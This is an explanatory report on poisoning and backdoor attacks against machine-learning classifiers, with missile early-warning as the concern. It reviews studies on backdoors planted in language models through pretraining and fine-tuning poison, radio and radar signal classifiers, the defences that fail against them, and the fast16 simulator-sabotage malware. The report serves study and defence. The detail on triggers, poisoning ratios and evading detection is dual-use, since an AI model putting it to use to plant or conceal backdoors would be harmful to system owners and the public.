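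Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption on language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models got more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

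The planted behaviour was harmless, as the model was supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's, a share more than 20 times as large.

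Anthropic's chart of the runs with 250 poisoned documents shows perplexity rising by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others. The smallest model had the weakest backdoor even though poison made up the largest share of its training data, the opposite of what one would expect if that share decided the outcome.

Souly and colleagues then checked the result by continuing the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poison from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference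 to the attack's success.

Based on the simple score above, this may be because more clean text does little to weaken the model's response to a trigger if the trigger almost never appears in that text. Another reason, the researchers suggest, is that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. The researchers tried only three quantities of poison, so they showed only that the threshold for one simple behaviour lay somewhere between 100 and 250. Their largest model was small by commercial standards. They did not test whether the backdoors from the main experiment would survive the further training that turns a language model into a product. In the German experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

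### What later studies changed

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor can survive further training. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text used to train three language models, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest agent ran the attacker's command on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle-sized agent and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. On general tests before the further training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean model of the same size 58.3 per cent.

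Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt, and the 92.7 per cent is the share of prompts on which at least one attempt worked. A backdoor with a 5 per cent chance of working on each independent attempt would score about 80 per cent by this measure. The other trigger reached only 10.5 per cent. When the researchers reduced the poison for that trigger to 2,500 documents, it worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single training run. That is ten times as many documents as in the 2025 study, for a much weaker effect, so the number required depends on the behaviour and the trigger.

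*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a language model with 4 billion parameters, each intended to plant hidden requests to outside software. As in the 2025 study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the threshold was higher. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common at about 1,000. The clean examples still mattered because they kept the behaviour conditional on the trigger. An attacker who used more poisoned than clean examples risked a model that misbehaved openly.

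These studies suggest that, at least in language models, a larger clean data set gives little protection against a fixed amount of poisoned data. They don't establish a single figure for how much poisoned data an attack needs.

### From text to sensors

A sensor classifier differs from a language model in ways that could make it easier or harder to poison.

The most obvious difference is the amount of data. An early-warning model might learn from a few thousand real launches, and 250 poisoned examples would be about 8 per cent of a set of 3,000, which would be much easier to notice than 250 among billions of words. But poisoning a small set might take far fewer than 250 examples. Engineers usually train a classifier on the same examples many times, whereas language models often train on most of their text only once, so each poisoned recording would have more chances to influence the result.

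Comparing the number of poisoned documents with the number of poisoned recordings is also unfair, because a model learns more from each document. In the 2025 study, each poisoned document contained at least 400 tokens of gibberish, and the model had to predict every token. The 250 documents therefore gave it at least 100,000 tokens to predict, while a labelled recording gives a classifier only one answer to learn.

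Triggers also differ between language models and early-warning models. A rare phrase is either in a text or not, and ordinary documents almost never contain it by chance. Sensor readings vary continuously, and noise, weather and processing can hide or imitate a weak signal. In this respect, the noisy classifier that Seddik and Seddik analysed is a better guide than a language model. Both the poisoning ratio and the strength of the trigger matter in that classifier. Another theoretical study, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), found that a higher poisoning ratio can strengthen a model's response to a weak trigger but weaken its response to a strong one.

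Experiments with cameras don't settle whether a backdoor in a sensor model depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports a backdoor in a model that finds objects in video. The attack's success rose with the poisoning ratio and levelled off above 0.9 per cent, but the researchers changed the ratio by changing the number of poisoned images, so the number and share rose together. Separating their effects would require keeping the number fixed and adding clean data, as Souly and colleagues did with text.

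## What has been demonstrated on radar and radio-signal classifiers?

Since 2019, researchers have planted backdoors in several models that classify radio signals, and in at least one that processes echoes from a real radar. Most of the attacks worked on nearly every triggered signal and barely changed accuracy on clean ones. These models are more like missile-warning models than language models are, because they process noisy antenna data. But none of the experiments described here used a missile-warning sensor, and only one tested a physical trigger on working hardware.

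Most of the demonstrations concern modulation, the standard scheme by which a transmitter varies a radio wave's strength, frequency or phase (its position within each cycle) to carry data. A modulation classifier takes a short stretch of signal and identifies the scheme, which helps civilian receivers decode the signal and militaries choose how to jam it. The input is a list of paired numbers that give the wave's strength and phase from moment to moment. A reviewer might spot a sticker in a photograph of a traffic sign, but would struggle to notice a slight change in thousands of such numbers.

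### The first radio backdoor

With US Army funding, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu carried out the earliest of these attacks in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019). They used a public data set that covers 11 modulation types at 20 noise levels, but tested the attack on only two of the types. Their attacker could alter the training data but had no access to the model, a type of neural network common in image recognition. The attacker shifted the phase of some signals of one type, which served as the trigger, and relabelled those signals as the other type.

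With 100 altered signals, the backdoor worked on more than 90 per cent of triggered signals at every noise level. Even with 400 altered signals, accuracy on clean signals stayed very close to that of an unaltered model. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu describe 100 signals as 10 per cent of the samples. This seems to mean 10 per cent of one modulation type, so the share of the two types together would be nearer 5 per cent.

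One of three defences tested was to rotate the phase of training signals at random, which should teach a model to ignore phase shifts. But this cut accuracy on clean signals from 80 to 52 per cent, and to 37 per cent when the receiver also rotated incoming signals, which would make the model useless.

The other two defences examined the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to an answer. A statistical test for outliers showed a clear difference with 480 altered signals but not with 48. Clustering, which groups similar activations, did better. With 80 altered signals, it separated clean from altered ones with more than 98 per cent accuracy. However, the last step of this method was a trained classifier, which would have needed examples already labelled as clean or altered, and a real defender would not have those labels. The result shows that altered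 signals leave distinct traces inside the model, but it is weaker evidence that an unsuspecting owner would find them.

### Poison with plausible labels

*Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2023) points out a simpler way to catch the 2019 attack. An older, hand-written method identifies modulation from statistics that a phase shift does not affect, so it would still give the original type for each altered signal and contradict the false label.

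Huang and colleagues designed their own attack to pass that check. Each poisoned signal is a genuine example of the type the attacker wants the model to report, changed so slightly that the older method's result still matches the label. However, its activations inside the network resemble those of a triggered signal of the other type. The model therefore learns to misclassify triggered signals even though the trigger never appears in the training data, so searching the data for a repeated mark would not reveal the attack.

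To calculate these changes, the attacker needs a copy of the pre-trained network that the victim starts from. The attacker must also be able to add signals to an open data set. The test again used two modulation types. At each noise level, the training set contained 100 poisoned signals and 400 clean ones. The poisoned signals made up 20 per cent of the set and 40 per cent of the modulation type they imitated. The attack succeeded almost every time when the trigger covered about a third of the signal, and the model made few mistakes on clean signals except in heavy noise.

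Clustering also worked against this attack, without any marked examples. Huang and colleagues sorted the activations for each modulation type into two groups, and only the poisoned type divided clearly. Larger triggers were easier to detect this way, and smaller ones were less likely to fool the model. On missile data, the method might wrongly suggest poisoning more often, because a class labelled "missile" could include several kinds of missile, which might form separate groups without any tampering.

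### Attackers who control the training

In two later papers, the attacker has far more power. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack on RF Signal Classification* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that pays an outside service to train its model. A dishonest employee of the service alters the data, rewrites the training procedure and refines the trigger while the model learns. The attacker later uses malware on the company's receiver to add the trigger to signals after they arrive.

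The attacks targeted two models. One sorted signals into 24 modulation types. The other used small quirks in each radio's hardware to identify which of 16 radios of the same make had sent a signal. This task is a little like telling a warhead from a good decoy, since both depend on slight differences between similar objects.

The researchers poisoned 10 per cent of the training data. The backdoor worked on 100 per cent of triggered signals in the modulation task and at least 99.28 per cent in the radio task, averaged over the answers the attacker could choose. Accuracy on signals without the trigger was at most about half a percentage point below that of an unaltered model, and in some versions slightly higher.

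In *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues followed in 2024 with a version that leaves every label unchanged. It succeeded at least 99.5 per cent of the time but needed a stronger trigger. In the modulation task, this trigger distorted the signal seven or eight times as much as the earlier trigger did, by the researchers' measure.

In the new procedure, the attacker left the labels unchanged but rewrote the loss function so that training pushed the model away from the correct label when the trigger was present. This required control of the training, so someone who could only alter recordings could not do it. An audit of the training code might detect the change, but an audit of the labels would not.

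Tang and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison. With false labels, poisoning about 1.4 per cent of the training set was enough in both tasks. That was roughly 1,100 signals in the modulation task and 28,000 in the radio task, whose training set was about 25 times as large. If a fixed number of poisoned examples were enough, as it seems to be in language models, the larger set should have needed a much smaller share. This is only weak evidence that success depends on the share, because the tasks, models and triggers all differed.

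### A metal trigger and a real radar

In the experiments so far, the trigger was a change to numbers in a file. An attacker without access to the receiver would have to put the trigger into a signal, and the air, the antenna and the receiver's electronics can each distort the trigger before it reaches the model. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would arrive unchanged.

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bi, Singha and colleagues tested a physical backdoor attack end to end on a system they built to recognise hand gestures. The system used a millimetre-wave radar, a short-range type that operates at very high frequencies and, like a warning radar, works from echoes. Three people performed six gestures, such as pushing and pulling, at distances of 0.8 to 2 metres, producing 8,640 recordings. The unaltered model combined an image network with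 one that handles sequences, and it classified 99.42 per cent of its test recordings correctly.

The trigger was a small metal reflector worn on the body. The attacker could not tamper with the model or the stored data, but could contribute recordings with false labels and knew the model's general design. At a poisoning rate of 40 per cent, the model classified a push as a pull in 84 per cent of recordings that contained the trigger. The attack succeeded less often when the movements were less alike, at a little over 60 per cent for one pair of gestures and 70 per cent for another. Hiding the reflector under clothing made almost no difference. The attack also worked in a classroom, although the clean training data came from a hallway.

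This backdoor would be easier to notice than the radio ones. Clean accuracy was about 95 per cent in the push-pull attack and about 90 per cent in another, which would look suspicious to anyone who knew that the system could score 99 per cent. The attack also needed a high poisoning rate, and success fell when the rate was below 40 per cent. Bi and colleagues do not say whether that figure is a share of the whole training set or of the examples of one gesture. Success also depended on careful planning, and the rate was 48 per cent when the researchers chose neither the reflector's position nor the poisoned moments carefully.

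### Triggers added before transmission

Two papers from Poznań University of Technology in Poland also deal with modulation classification. In one, *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, Salmi and Bogucka (2025) argue that attacks on stored data are often impractical because security staff may notice the intrusion and restore a clean copy. Their attacker instead manipulates signals before they leave the transmitter so that its amplifier distorts them, and this distortion serves as the trigger. They call the attack physical, but they simulated the transmitter, the radio path and the receiver.

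The experiment used 10,000 simulated signals and 11 modulation types. With a poisoning ratio of 5 per cent and moderate noise, the attack succeeded about 95 per cent of the time. The 2019 attack needed a ratio of 12 per cent to match that success rate in the same simulation. Accuracy on clean signals stayed within about 2 per cent of the unaltered model's.

The attacker would probably need more access than the argument suggests, because the attack also changes the labels of the poisoned signals, which are part of the stored data set. The attacker might not need access to the labels if the people who collected the data accepted the modulation that the transmitter reported.

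Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, assume an attacker who has the training data but does not know the model's internals. The attacker estimates which part of a signal most influences a classifier and puts the trigger there. The attack worked on three neural network designs without visibly reducing accuracy on clean signals, though its success rate against one of them was only 69 per cent in the heaviest noise and 80 per cent in the lightest. The paper's "poisoning ratio" of 4 per cent is the share of each signal that the trigger covers. The paper does not report what share of the training examples contained the trigger.

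| Experiment | Task | What the attacker can do | Poisoning ratio | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davaslioglu and Sagduyu | 2 modulation types | Alter data and labels | About 5% | Almost unchanged | Over 90% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2 modulation types | Add data, copy the starting network | 20% | Few errors except in heavy noise | Nearly 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 24 modulation types; 16 radios | Control training and the receiver | 10% | At most 0.5 points lower | 99.3–100% |
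| Tang and colleagues, labels unchanged | Same two tasks | Control training and the receiver, but not labels | Up to 10% | At most 0.5 points lower | 99.5–100% |
| Bi and colleagues | 6 gestures, real radar | Contribute labelled recordings | 40%, basis unclear | About 4 to 9 points lower | About 60–84% |
| Salmi and Bogucka, amplifier trigger | 11 modulation types, simulated | Alter transmissions and labels | 5% | Within about 2% | About 95% |
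| Salmi and Bogucka, targeted trigger | 11 modulation types, simulated | Alter transmissions and labels | Not reported | Almost unchanged | 69–80% |

### Which defences worked

Besides clustering, the researchers mostly tested two defences that others had developed for images. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would make the model put every input in that class, and it flags the model if one class needs a much smaller change than the others. STRIP alters an incoming signal in many ways and checks whether the model's classification changes. If it hardly ever does, a trigger may be controlling the classification.

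Neural Cleanse and STRIP both failed to detect the attacks by Zhao and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues. Neural Cleanse gives each model an anomaly score, and a score above 2 suggests a backdoor, but every backdoored model scored below 2. Under STRIP, the models' answers to triggered signals varied about as much as their answers to clean ones.

Salmi and Bogucka got similar results. Against the amplifier trigger, Neural Cleanse gave scores of 0.92 to 1.13, and STRIP could separate triggered from clean signals with less than 54 per cent confidence, barely better than chance. Salmi and Bogucka suggest that Neural Cleanse failed because it searches for a pattern added to the signal, whereas an amplifier distorts the signal in a more complicated way. Their second paper reports the same Neural Cleanse range and STRIP confidence for a different trigger. Counting those figures as one result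 is safer until someone else repeats the tests.

Clustering detected the attacks of 2019 and 2023, but did not meaningfully separate clean signals from those with the amplifier trigger. In the second paper by Salmi and Bogucka, it detected 8 per cent of the new attack, compared with 29 and 72 per cent for two older ones. Neural Cleanse and STRIP also detected the attack with the 72 per cent figure. A defence can therefore work against one trigger and miss another, even in the same task.

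All these tests come from researchers who were presenting a new attack, though Huang and colleagues also offered a defence. Such researchers have a reason to refine a trigger until standard defences miss it, and less reason to improve the defences. Zhao, Tang and their colleagues did not report a clustering test. The failures show that an owner can't rely on these tools as they are, but not that a defender who adapted them to a particular sensor would fail.

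Bi and colleagues propose three defences for their radar but did not test them. The first is to combine the radar with cameras or laser sensors, though they warn that attackers could plant backdoors in the models for those sensors too. The second is to train a separate model to spot metal reflectors. The third is to add correctly labelled recordings that contain the trigger to the training data. The last two require the owner to know roughly what the trigger is, which the owner of a warning model would have to guess.

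### What noise and distance do to a trigger

Noise can hide a trigger even when the signal carrying it is still very clear. If an echo is 100 times as strong as the noise and a trigger changes the echo by 1 per cent, the change is only about as strong as the noise. Combining many measurements can make the trigger easier for a model to detect, because averaging tends to reduce random noise while preserving a consistent trigger.

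The experiments with more realistic noise show this effect. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, the signal and the noise are equally strong, and at −16 decibels the noise is about 40 times as strong. In the second paper by Salmi and Bogucka, one of the older attacks succeeded 74 per cent of the time at 16 decibels but 23 per cent at −16. The success rate of their own trigger fell much less. The amplifier trigger's success rate stayed above 92 per cent between −8 and 10 decibels, while the rates of two earlier attacks fell below 80 and 70 per cent at the noisy end of that range. An attacker who plans for noise can therefore keep much of a backdoor's effect, at least in simulation.

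Some published success rates come from easy conditions. Zhao, Tang and their colleagues used modulation data in which the signal was 1,000 times as strong as the noise, and they took the 16 radios' signals from an existing data set recorded at a distance of two feet. Their trigger did not have to travel over the air. Success rates in heavy noise can also mislead, because a model that can only guess between two types will give the attacker's answer about half the time even without a backdoor.

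Bi and colleagues tested their best backdoored model on the real radar, varying the wearer's position within 2 metres of the antenna. The trigger worked at every angle they tried, up to 30 degrees to either side, including angles missing from the training data. It failed a few times when they changed the distance, perhaps because the echo became stronger or weaker.

The gesture experiment can't show whether a trigger would survive in the much sparser data from a warning radar. A person at 2 metres fills many cells of the radar's picture, while a distant warhead may fill only one. Doubling the distance to a target also cuts its echo to about a sixteenth, because the signal spreads out on the way there and the echo spreads out again on the way back. Large warning radars compensate with enormous power and large antennas, so their targets are not necessarily lost in noise.

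### How much applies to missile warning

The basic vulnerability should carry over to early-warning models, since nothing obvious about infrared or radar data from missiles would prevent it. Several groups have planted backdoors in networks of different designs, using both recorded and software-generated signals. The networks learned triggers from raw sensor data much as others learn them from pictures and text. The radio experiments also suggest that ordinary accuracy tests would often miss the backdoor, although the gesture radar is an exception.

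The very small poisoning ratios reported for language models have less support in radar and radio-signal classifiers. The lowest ratio found sufficient in these experiments is about 1.4 per cent, in an attack where the attacker controlled the training. In a set of 3,000 real launches, that would be 42 recordings. An insider could plausibly alter that many files, but if the labels were false, reviewers could find them by comparing each launch with public records.

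How an attacker would get access is a bigger uncertainty. In nearly all the experiments, the attacker could change labels, supply them or control the training. Huang and colleagues kept the labels plausible, but their attacker could still write carefully calculated signals into the data set. None of the experiments tested an attacker who could act only through recordings that the victim made and labelled. The results are therefore good reason to worry about a dishonest contractor or an intruder, but much weaker evidence about a rival state that can only influence how its own missiles look to someone else's sensors.

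Warning systems also have more time than a modulation classifier, which judges a short stretch of signal once. Satellites and radars may observe a missile for minutes. If a model judged the same missile ten times and each judgement were independent, a backdoor that worked 80 per cent of the time would make it wrong all ten times in only about 11 per cent of cases. But the same trigger would be present each time, so the judgements would not be independent and the attacker's chances could be much better. Conventional software could also check whether an object's path fits its label, much as the older modulation method exposes the false labels of 2019.

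Experiments on synthetic-aperture radar or infrared target recognition would be better evidence, because both are closer to the sensors in a warning system than a modulation classifier is. Synthetic-aperture radar combines many echoes into a detailed image, and infrared target recognition identifies objects by their heat. A backdoor test on either would be most informative if the trigger were a property of a real object and the researchers recorded it through a real sensor at a realistic range.

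The sim-to-real gap, the loss of accuracy when a model trained on simulated data is used on real data, could weaken a backdoor as well as the model's ordinary performance. An attacker who planted a backdoor through simulated missile data would need the real trigger to look enough like the simulated one. Neither paper by Salmi and Bogucka tests this, because in each the same simulation produced the training and test signals, so the trigger took much the same form in both.

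## How could a tampered simulator corrupt a warning model?

In most of the radio experiments, the attacker altered signals one by one. Someone who could alter a simulator could instead make one change to its code or settings that affected every example it made from then on. Nobody has publicly reported this happening to a missile-warning simulator, but security researchers have documented malicious software that falsified simulations of nuclear explosions.

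### How a simulator makes a training example

A training example starts as an entry in a scenario, which gives the type of missile, its launch site and target, the time of day and the weather. The simulator uses the missile's thrust and weight, gravity and air resistance to calculate the missile's position at each moment.

The simulator then calculates what the missile would emit or reflect. The infrared signal a satellite sees depends mainly on the temperature and chemistry of the exhaust, while a radar echo depends on the object's shape and material and the angle from which the pulse arrives. *IRASNet* (2024) describes a set of radar images of army vehicles that were simulated from detailed computer-aided design models using ray tracing, which follows the waves as they bounce off each surface.

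The simulator next accounts for the atmosphere, which blocks some infrared wavelengths almost completely and lets others through. MODTRAN, a program that the US Air Force helped develop and civilian scientists also use, calculates how much gets through. The simulator then adds the background, such as sunlit cloud or warm ground, and imitates the sensor's blur, noise and limited range of brightness. DIRSIG, a program from the Rochester Institute of Technology, does much of this for cameras and infrared sensors in general.

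A very simplified formula for one infrared measurement is:

signal = *g* × (*τ* × *I* / *R*² + *b*) + noise

Here *I* is the strength of the exhaust's infrared glow in the satellite's direction, *τ* is the fraction that the air lets through, *R* is the distance, *b* is the background and *g* is the sensor's sensitivity. A real simulator repeats a much more detailed calculation for many wavelengths, pixels and moments.

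Finally, the simulator copies the label from the scenario, so if the scenario contains a launch, the example says "launch".

### One change, thousands of examples

If someone raises *I* for one type of missile, every simulated launch of that type becomes too bright, whatever the weather or launch site.

The usual checks would not detect the tampering. A reviewer would find that the labels match the scenarios, because each example labelled "launch" comes from a simulated launch. Each file's hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, would also match, because nobody changed the files after the simulator wrote them. A signed record of the files' origin would be accurate too.

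In a simple example, a model separates launches from harmless heat sources by brightness alone. Harmless sources average 40 units and real launches average 80, and brightness in each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. With equal numbers of each in the training set, the best dividing line is at 60, and the model misses about 2 per cent of launches. If someone adds 20 units to the brightness of every simulated launch, the line moves to 70. Testing the model on data from the same simulator could make matters worse.

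| Training data | Dividing line | Launches missed in simulated tests | Real launches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered simulator | 60 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Launches 20 units too bright | 70 | 0.1% | 15.9% |

A model trained on the altered simulator scores better in testing but misses seven times as many real launches. A real model would use many more features than brightness, which could make the damage smaller or harder to predict. But the test data would still contain the same error as the training data. Only recordings of real launches that included missiles of the affected type could expose it.

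The error in this example is always present. A change to the simulator that took effect only under one rare condition could instead plant a backdoor triggered by that condition, as long as the real condition resembled the simulated one.

### Four kinds of error

The parts of the calculation can fail in different ways, and some are much easier to check against reality than others.

| What is wrong | Likely effect on the model | Comparison that could reveal it |
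|---|---|---|
| Signature: how brightly a missile glows or how strongly it reflects radar | It misses that missile, or mistakes something else for it | Recorded flights of the same missile |
| Background: clouds, fires, ground, atmosphere | It raises false alarms in ordinary conditions, or misses missiles against some backgrounds | Real recordings with no missile in them |
| Sensor response: sensitivity, blur, noise, overload | Its accuracy falls on all kinds of real data | Recordings of sources with known strength, such as stars or test objects |
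| Scenario mix: which attacks appear, and how often | It is overconfident or underconfident, and may not recognise an attack that the scenarios left out | A second set of scenarios from independent analysts |

Background errors should be the easiest to find, because satellites and radars constantly record scenes without missiles. Signature errors are harder to find for a rival's missiles than for a country's own. A country can measure its own missiles at close range, but for a rival's it has only distant recordings of test flights and whatever its spies can learn.

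Errors in the simulator can also cancel out. The formula multiplies *g* by *I*, so if a simulated plume is 25 per cent too bright and the simulated sensor is 20 per cent too insensitive, the plume will appear at the right brightness, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. That missile will match a real recording, but every other source will look 20 per cent too faint. This can happen without bad intent, because engineers often adjust uncertain numbers until the output matches a test. Such errors are easier to find if each part of the simulator is checked separately, as well as the final picture.

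The scenario mix is the hardest part to check because there is no correct answer to compare it with. A classifier learns both what each class looks like and how common it is in the training data. Suppose half the training examples show attacks and the model reports a 90 per cent chance of an attack, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one in a million such inputs came from an attack, the correct odds would be about 9 to a million, or roughly one chance in 110,000. Engineers can correct for this when they know the true rate, but nobody knows it for nuclear attack.

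A saboteur could exploit the same arithmetic by raising the odds of an attack in the training data. If the model's probabilities accurately reflect that data, a tenfold increase in those odds raises the odds in every answer tenfold. A reviewer might not object, because any useful training set has to contain far more attacks than history does.

### A documented case of simulator sabotage

SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes malicious software from 2005 that made high-precision calculation programs give slightly wrong answers. It altered the programs as they loaded, so the copies on the disk stayed intact. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, found that the malicious software matched engineering and physics simulators, but could not establish the saboteurs' goal.

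Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that researchers at Symantec, another security company, then worked out what Fast16 was for. It became active only when one of at least two commercial programs was simulating a particular kind of high-explosive detonation. As the simulated uranium core approached the point where a chain reaction would begin, Fast16 replaced the results with false ones that made the pressure look too low, so the engineers would have concluded that their design had failed.

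David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear weapons programmes, told Zero Day that the engineers probably would not have noticed anything unusual if the software had lowered the values by 1 to 5 per cent. He believes the target was Iran but could not rule out North Korea or Syria. Nobody has publicly established when the software was used or how much time its victims lost.

Repeating the calculation on a second computer would not necessarily have exposed the tampering, because Fast16 copied itself across the local network so that other machines gave the same wrong answers. SentinelLABS points out that repeating it on a truly separate system would have defeated the attack.

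The case is strong evidence that a capable state would consider a simulator worth attacking and could corrupt it with errors too small to notice. A training simulator would be an easier target in one respect, because engineers who generate 100,000 training examples will look at very few of them, whereas weapons engineers study each result closely.

The saboteurs behind fast16 had to know a lot about their target. It worked with eight to ten versions of one of the engineers' programs, and the Symantec researchers suspect that its developers kept receiving intelligence about which version the engineers used. Their goal was also simpler than corrupting a warning model, because any result that looked like failure would waste the engineers' time. Someone who wanted a model to miss a particular missile would have to predict what the model would learn from the altered data after other engineers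 had mixed in real recordings and made their own design choices.

Some research examines attacks on models that learn from a simulator, though it concerns power stations. Spirito and Lamb (2023), in *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*, connected a commercial simulator of a nuclear power plant to models that detected malfunctions and forecast readings. They attacked the training data, the live data and the models themselves. Hand-tuned models and models built by automated tools withstood the attacks about equally well.

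Spirito and Lamb corrupted training data rather than the simulator, so their work doesn't test the attack described here, but it does illustrate a practical problem. They were interested in advanced reactors but found no sufficiently detailed simulation of one, so they used an existing type of reactor. The builders of an early-warning model might have to make a similar substitution for a rival's newest missile.

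### How closely simulations match measurements

Even a simulator that no one has tampered with leaves a sim-to-real gap. Suppose a classifier is tested twice on the same measured images, scoring 98 per cent after training on measured images and 80 per cent after training on simulated ones. The gap is then 18 points. These numbers are invented, but the best-known public data set for such comparisons is designed for this kind of test.

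The US Air Force Research Laboratory released that data set, called SAMPLE, in 2019. It contains 1,345 pairs of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Each pair has a measured image and a simulated image of the same type of vehicle from the same angle. Researchers usually train a model on the simulated images and test it on the measured ones. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) gives the standard split as 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing, with the test images taken from a slightly steeper angle.

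SAMPLE tests simulation under unusually favorable conditions. Its makers knew the measured vehicles in detail and worked hard to match them. The same paper calls this unlikely in real operations, where vehicles may differ a lot from the computer models. They also shifted the measured images so that each vehicle sat exactly where it did in the simulated one. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) objects that this requires knowing which vehicle is in the picture, which is what the classifier is supposed to determine.

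Even so, the simulated and measured images in SAMPLE visibly differ. The simulated vehicles stand on a uniform rough surface, and *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) reports noticeable differences in how strongly the ground reflects and in speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar images. A model that relied on the simulated ground would do worse on real ground.

A shared background can cause the opposite mistake. The measured images in SAMPLE come from an older collection, MSTAR, and *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) warns that MSTAR's training and test images have related backgrounds. A model can therefore score well partly by recognising the ground under a vehicle, which makes its accuracy a poor measure of how well it recognises vehicles. Engineers could make the same error if they tested a warning model on recordings from the same few test ranges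 that supplied its training data.

SAMPLE scores are therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast for missile warning. Nobody can bring a rival's missile to a test site and measure it from every side. Radar images of parked vehicles also differ from infrared recordings of rocket exhaust, so the size of the gap would be different even if the basic problem were the same.

The gap can also hide sabotage. Engineers expect a model trained on simulations to do somewhat worse on real data, so a further loss of one or two percentage points would not surprise them. The loss might not even be measurable, because on a test of 539 images, a model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent will often score anywhere from about 87.5 to 92.5 per cent by chance.

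Engineers can make a model less dependent on any one assumption by varying the simulator's settings at random, such as by making the same missile brighter in some training examples and dimmer in others. An altered brightness setting would then do less harm if the random variation was larger than the alteration. But this also makes the model less sensitive to small differences, which it may need to tell a warhead from a decoy.

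Another option is to use more than one simulator. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) does this to improve target recognition, but the same approach could also help catch tampering. If two teams wrote their simulators separately, an unexplained disagreement between the simulators would be a reason to look for an error. Both simulators would still be wrong if the teams had started from the same false report about a missile.

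### Accreditation

The US military has an official process for deciding whether to trust a simulator. Verification checks that the code does the calculations its designers intended. Validation compares the results with measurements. Accreditation is an official finding, based on both, that the simulator is fit for a stated use. In a budget document for 2018, the Missile Defense Agency said it based its confidence in simulations on this process, and that flight tests provided the data to anchor them.

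One form of validation is to simulate a flight that has already happened. Defense Daily reports that the agency reconstructed an earlier flight test this way to provide data for validating its models. If the simulated radar track or infrared signal differs from the recorded one, engineers know something is wrong and can look for the cause.

GAO, the auditing body that reviewed the 1979 false alarm, found in *Missile Defense* (2018) that the agency had relied on many unaccredited models in operational ground tests between 2015 and 2017, although Pentagon policy required accreditation. These models simulate missiles, radars and other components, and need not involve machine learning. GAO warned that using them without accreditation increased the risk of distorted results. It also found that the agency did not tell some decision-makers about the models' limitations.

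The Defense Department accepted GAO's recommendation to use only validated and accredited models in operational tests and now considers it closed, but GAO still lists it as open. By August 2023, the team responsible for independent testing reported that only a few models remained unaccredited. GAO also lists as open its recommendation that the agency disclose the accreditation status and limits of its models when it delivers a new capability.

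The Pentagon's test office, formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judged the simulations inadequate for assessing how the whole missile-defence system would perform in operation. Its review for the 2024 fiscal year, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, found that more than 90 per cent of the models of sensors and other system components in ground tests were accredited, but that newer models of enemy missiles and models of the debris left by an interception were not.

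These findings are compatible with GAO's "small number", because the share of accredited models is a poor measure of the remaining risk. The agency that owns the radars can measure them at any time, but it can't measure an adversary's new missile, and a warning model would depend heavily on the simulation of that missile. Accreditation is therefore lacking where a false signature would be hardest to detect.

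DOT&E has also rejected a test because of its simulations. In November 2023, the US Army held a three-day simulated air battle to assess a new radar for its Patriot missile batteries. The approved test plan required accredited simulation tools, but the tools had no accreditation. DOT&E ruled the assessment inadequate because, without accreditation, it was uncertain whether the results represented reality. A year later, the Army had conditional accreditation for some of the simulated scenarios, but DOT&E reported that the problems persisted.

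DOT&E published its latest review in March, in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Independent accreditation had sped up, but DOT&E still found "significant gaps", including the debris models and the lack of an accredited model of Patriot. Opponents were developing missiles faster than the agency could model them. In 2024 the agency cut funding for a detailed digital simulation of the whole missile-defence system, and the funding was not restored in 2025. DOT&E says the system's effectiveness can't be fully assessed without such a simulation.

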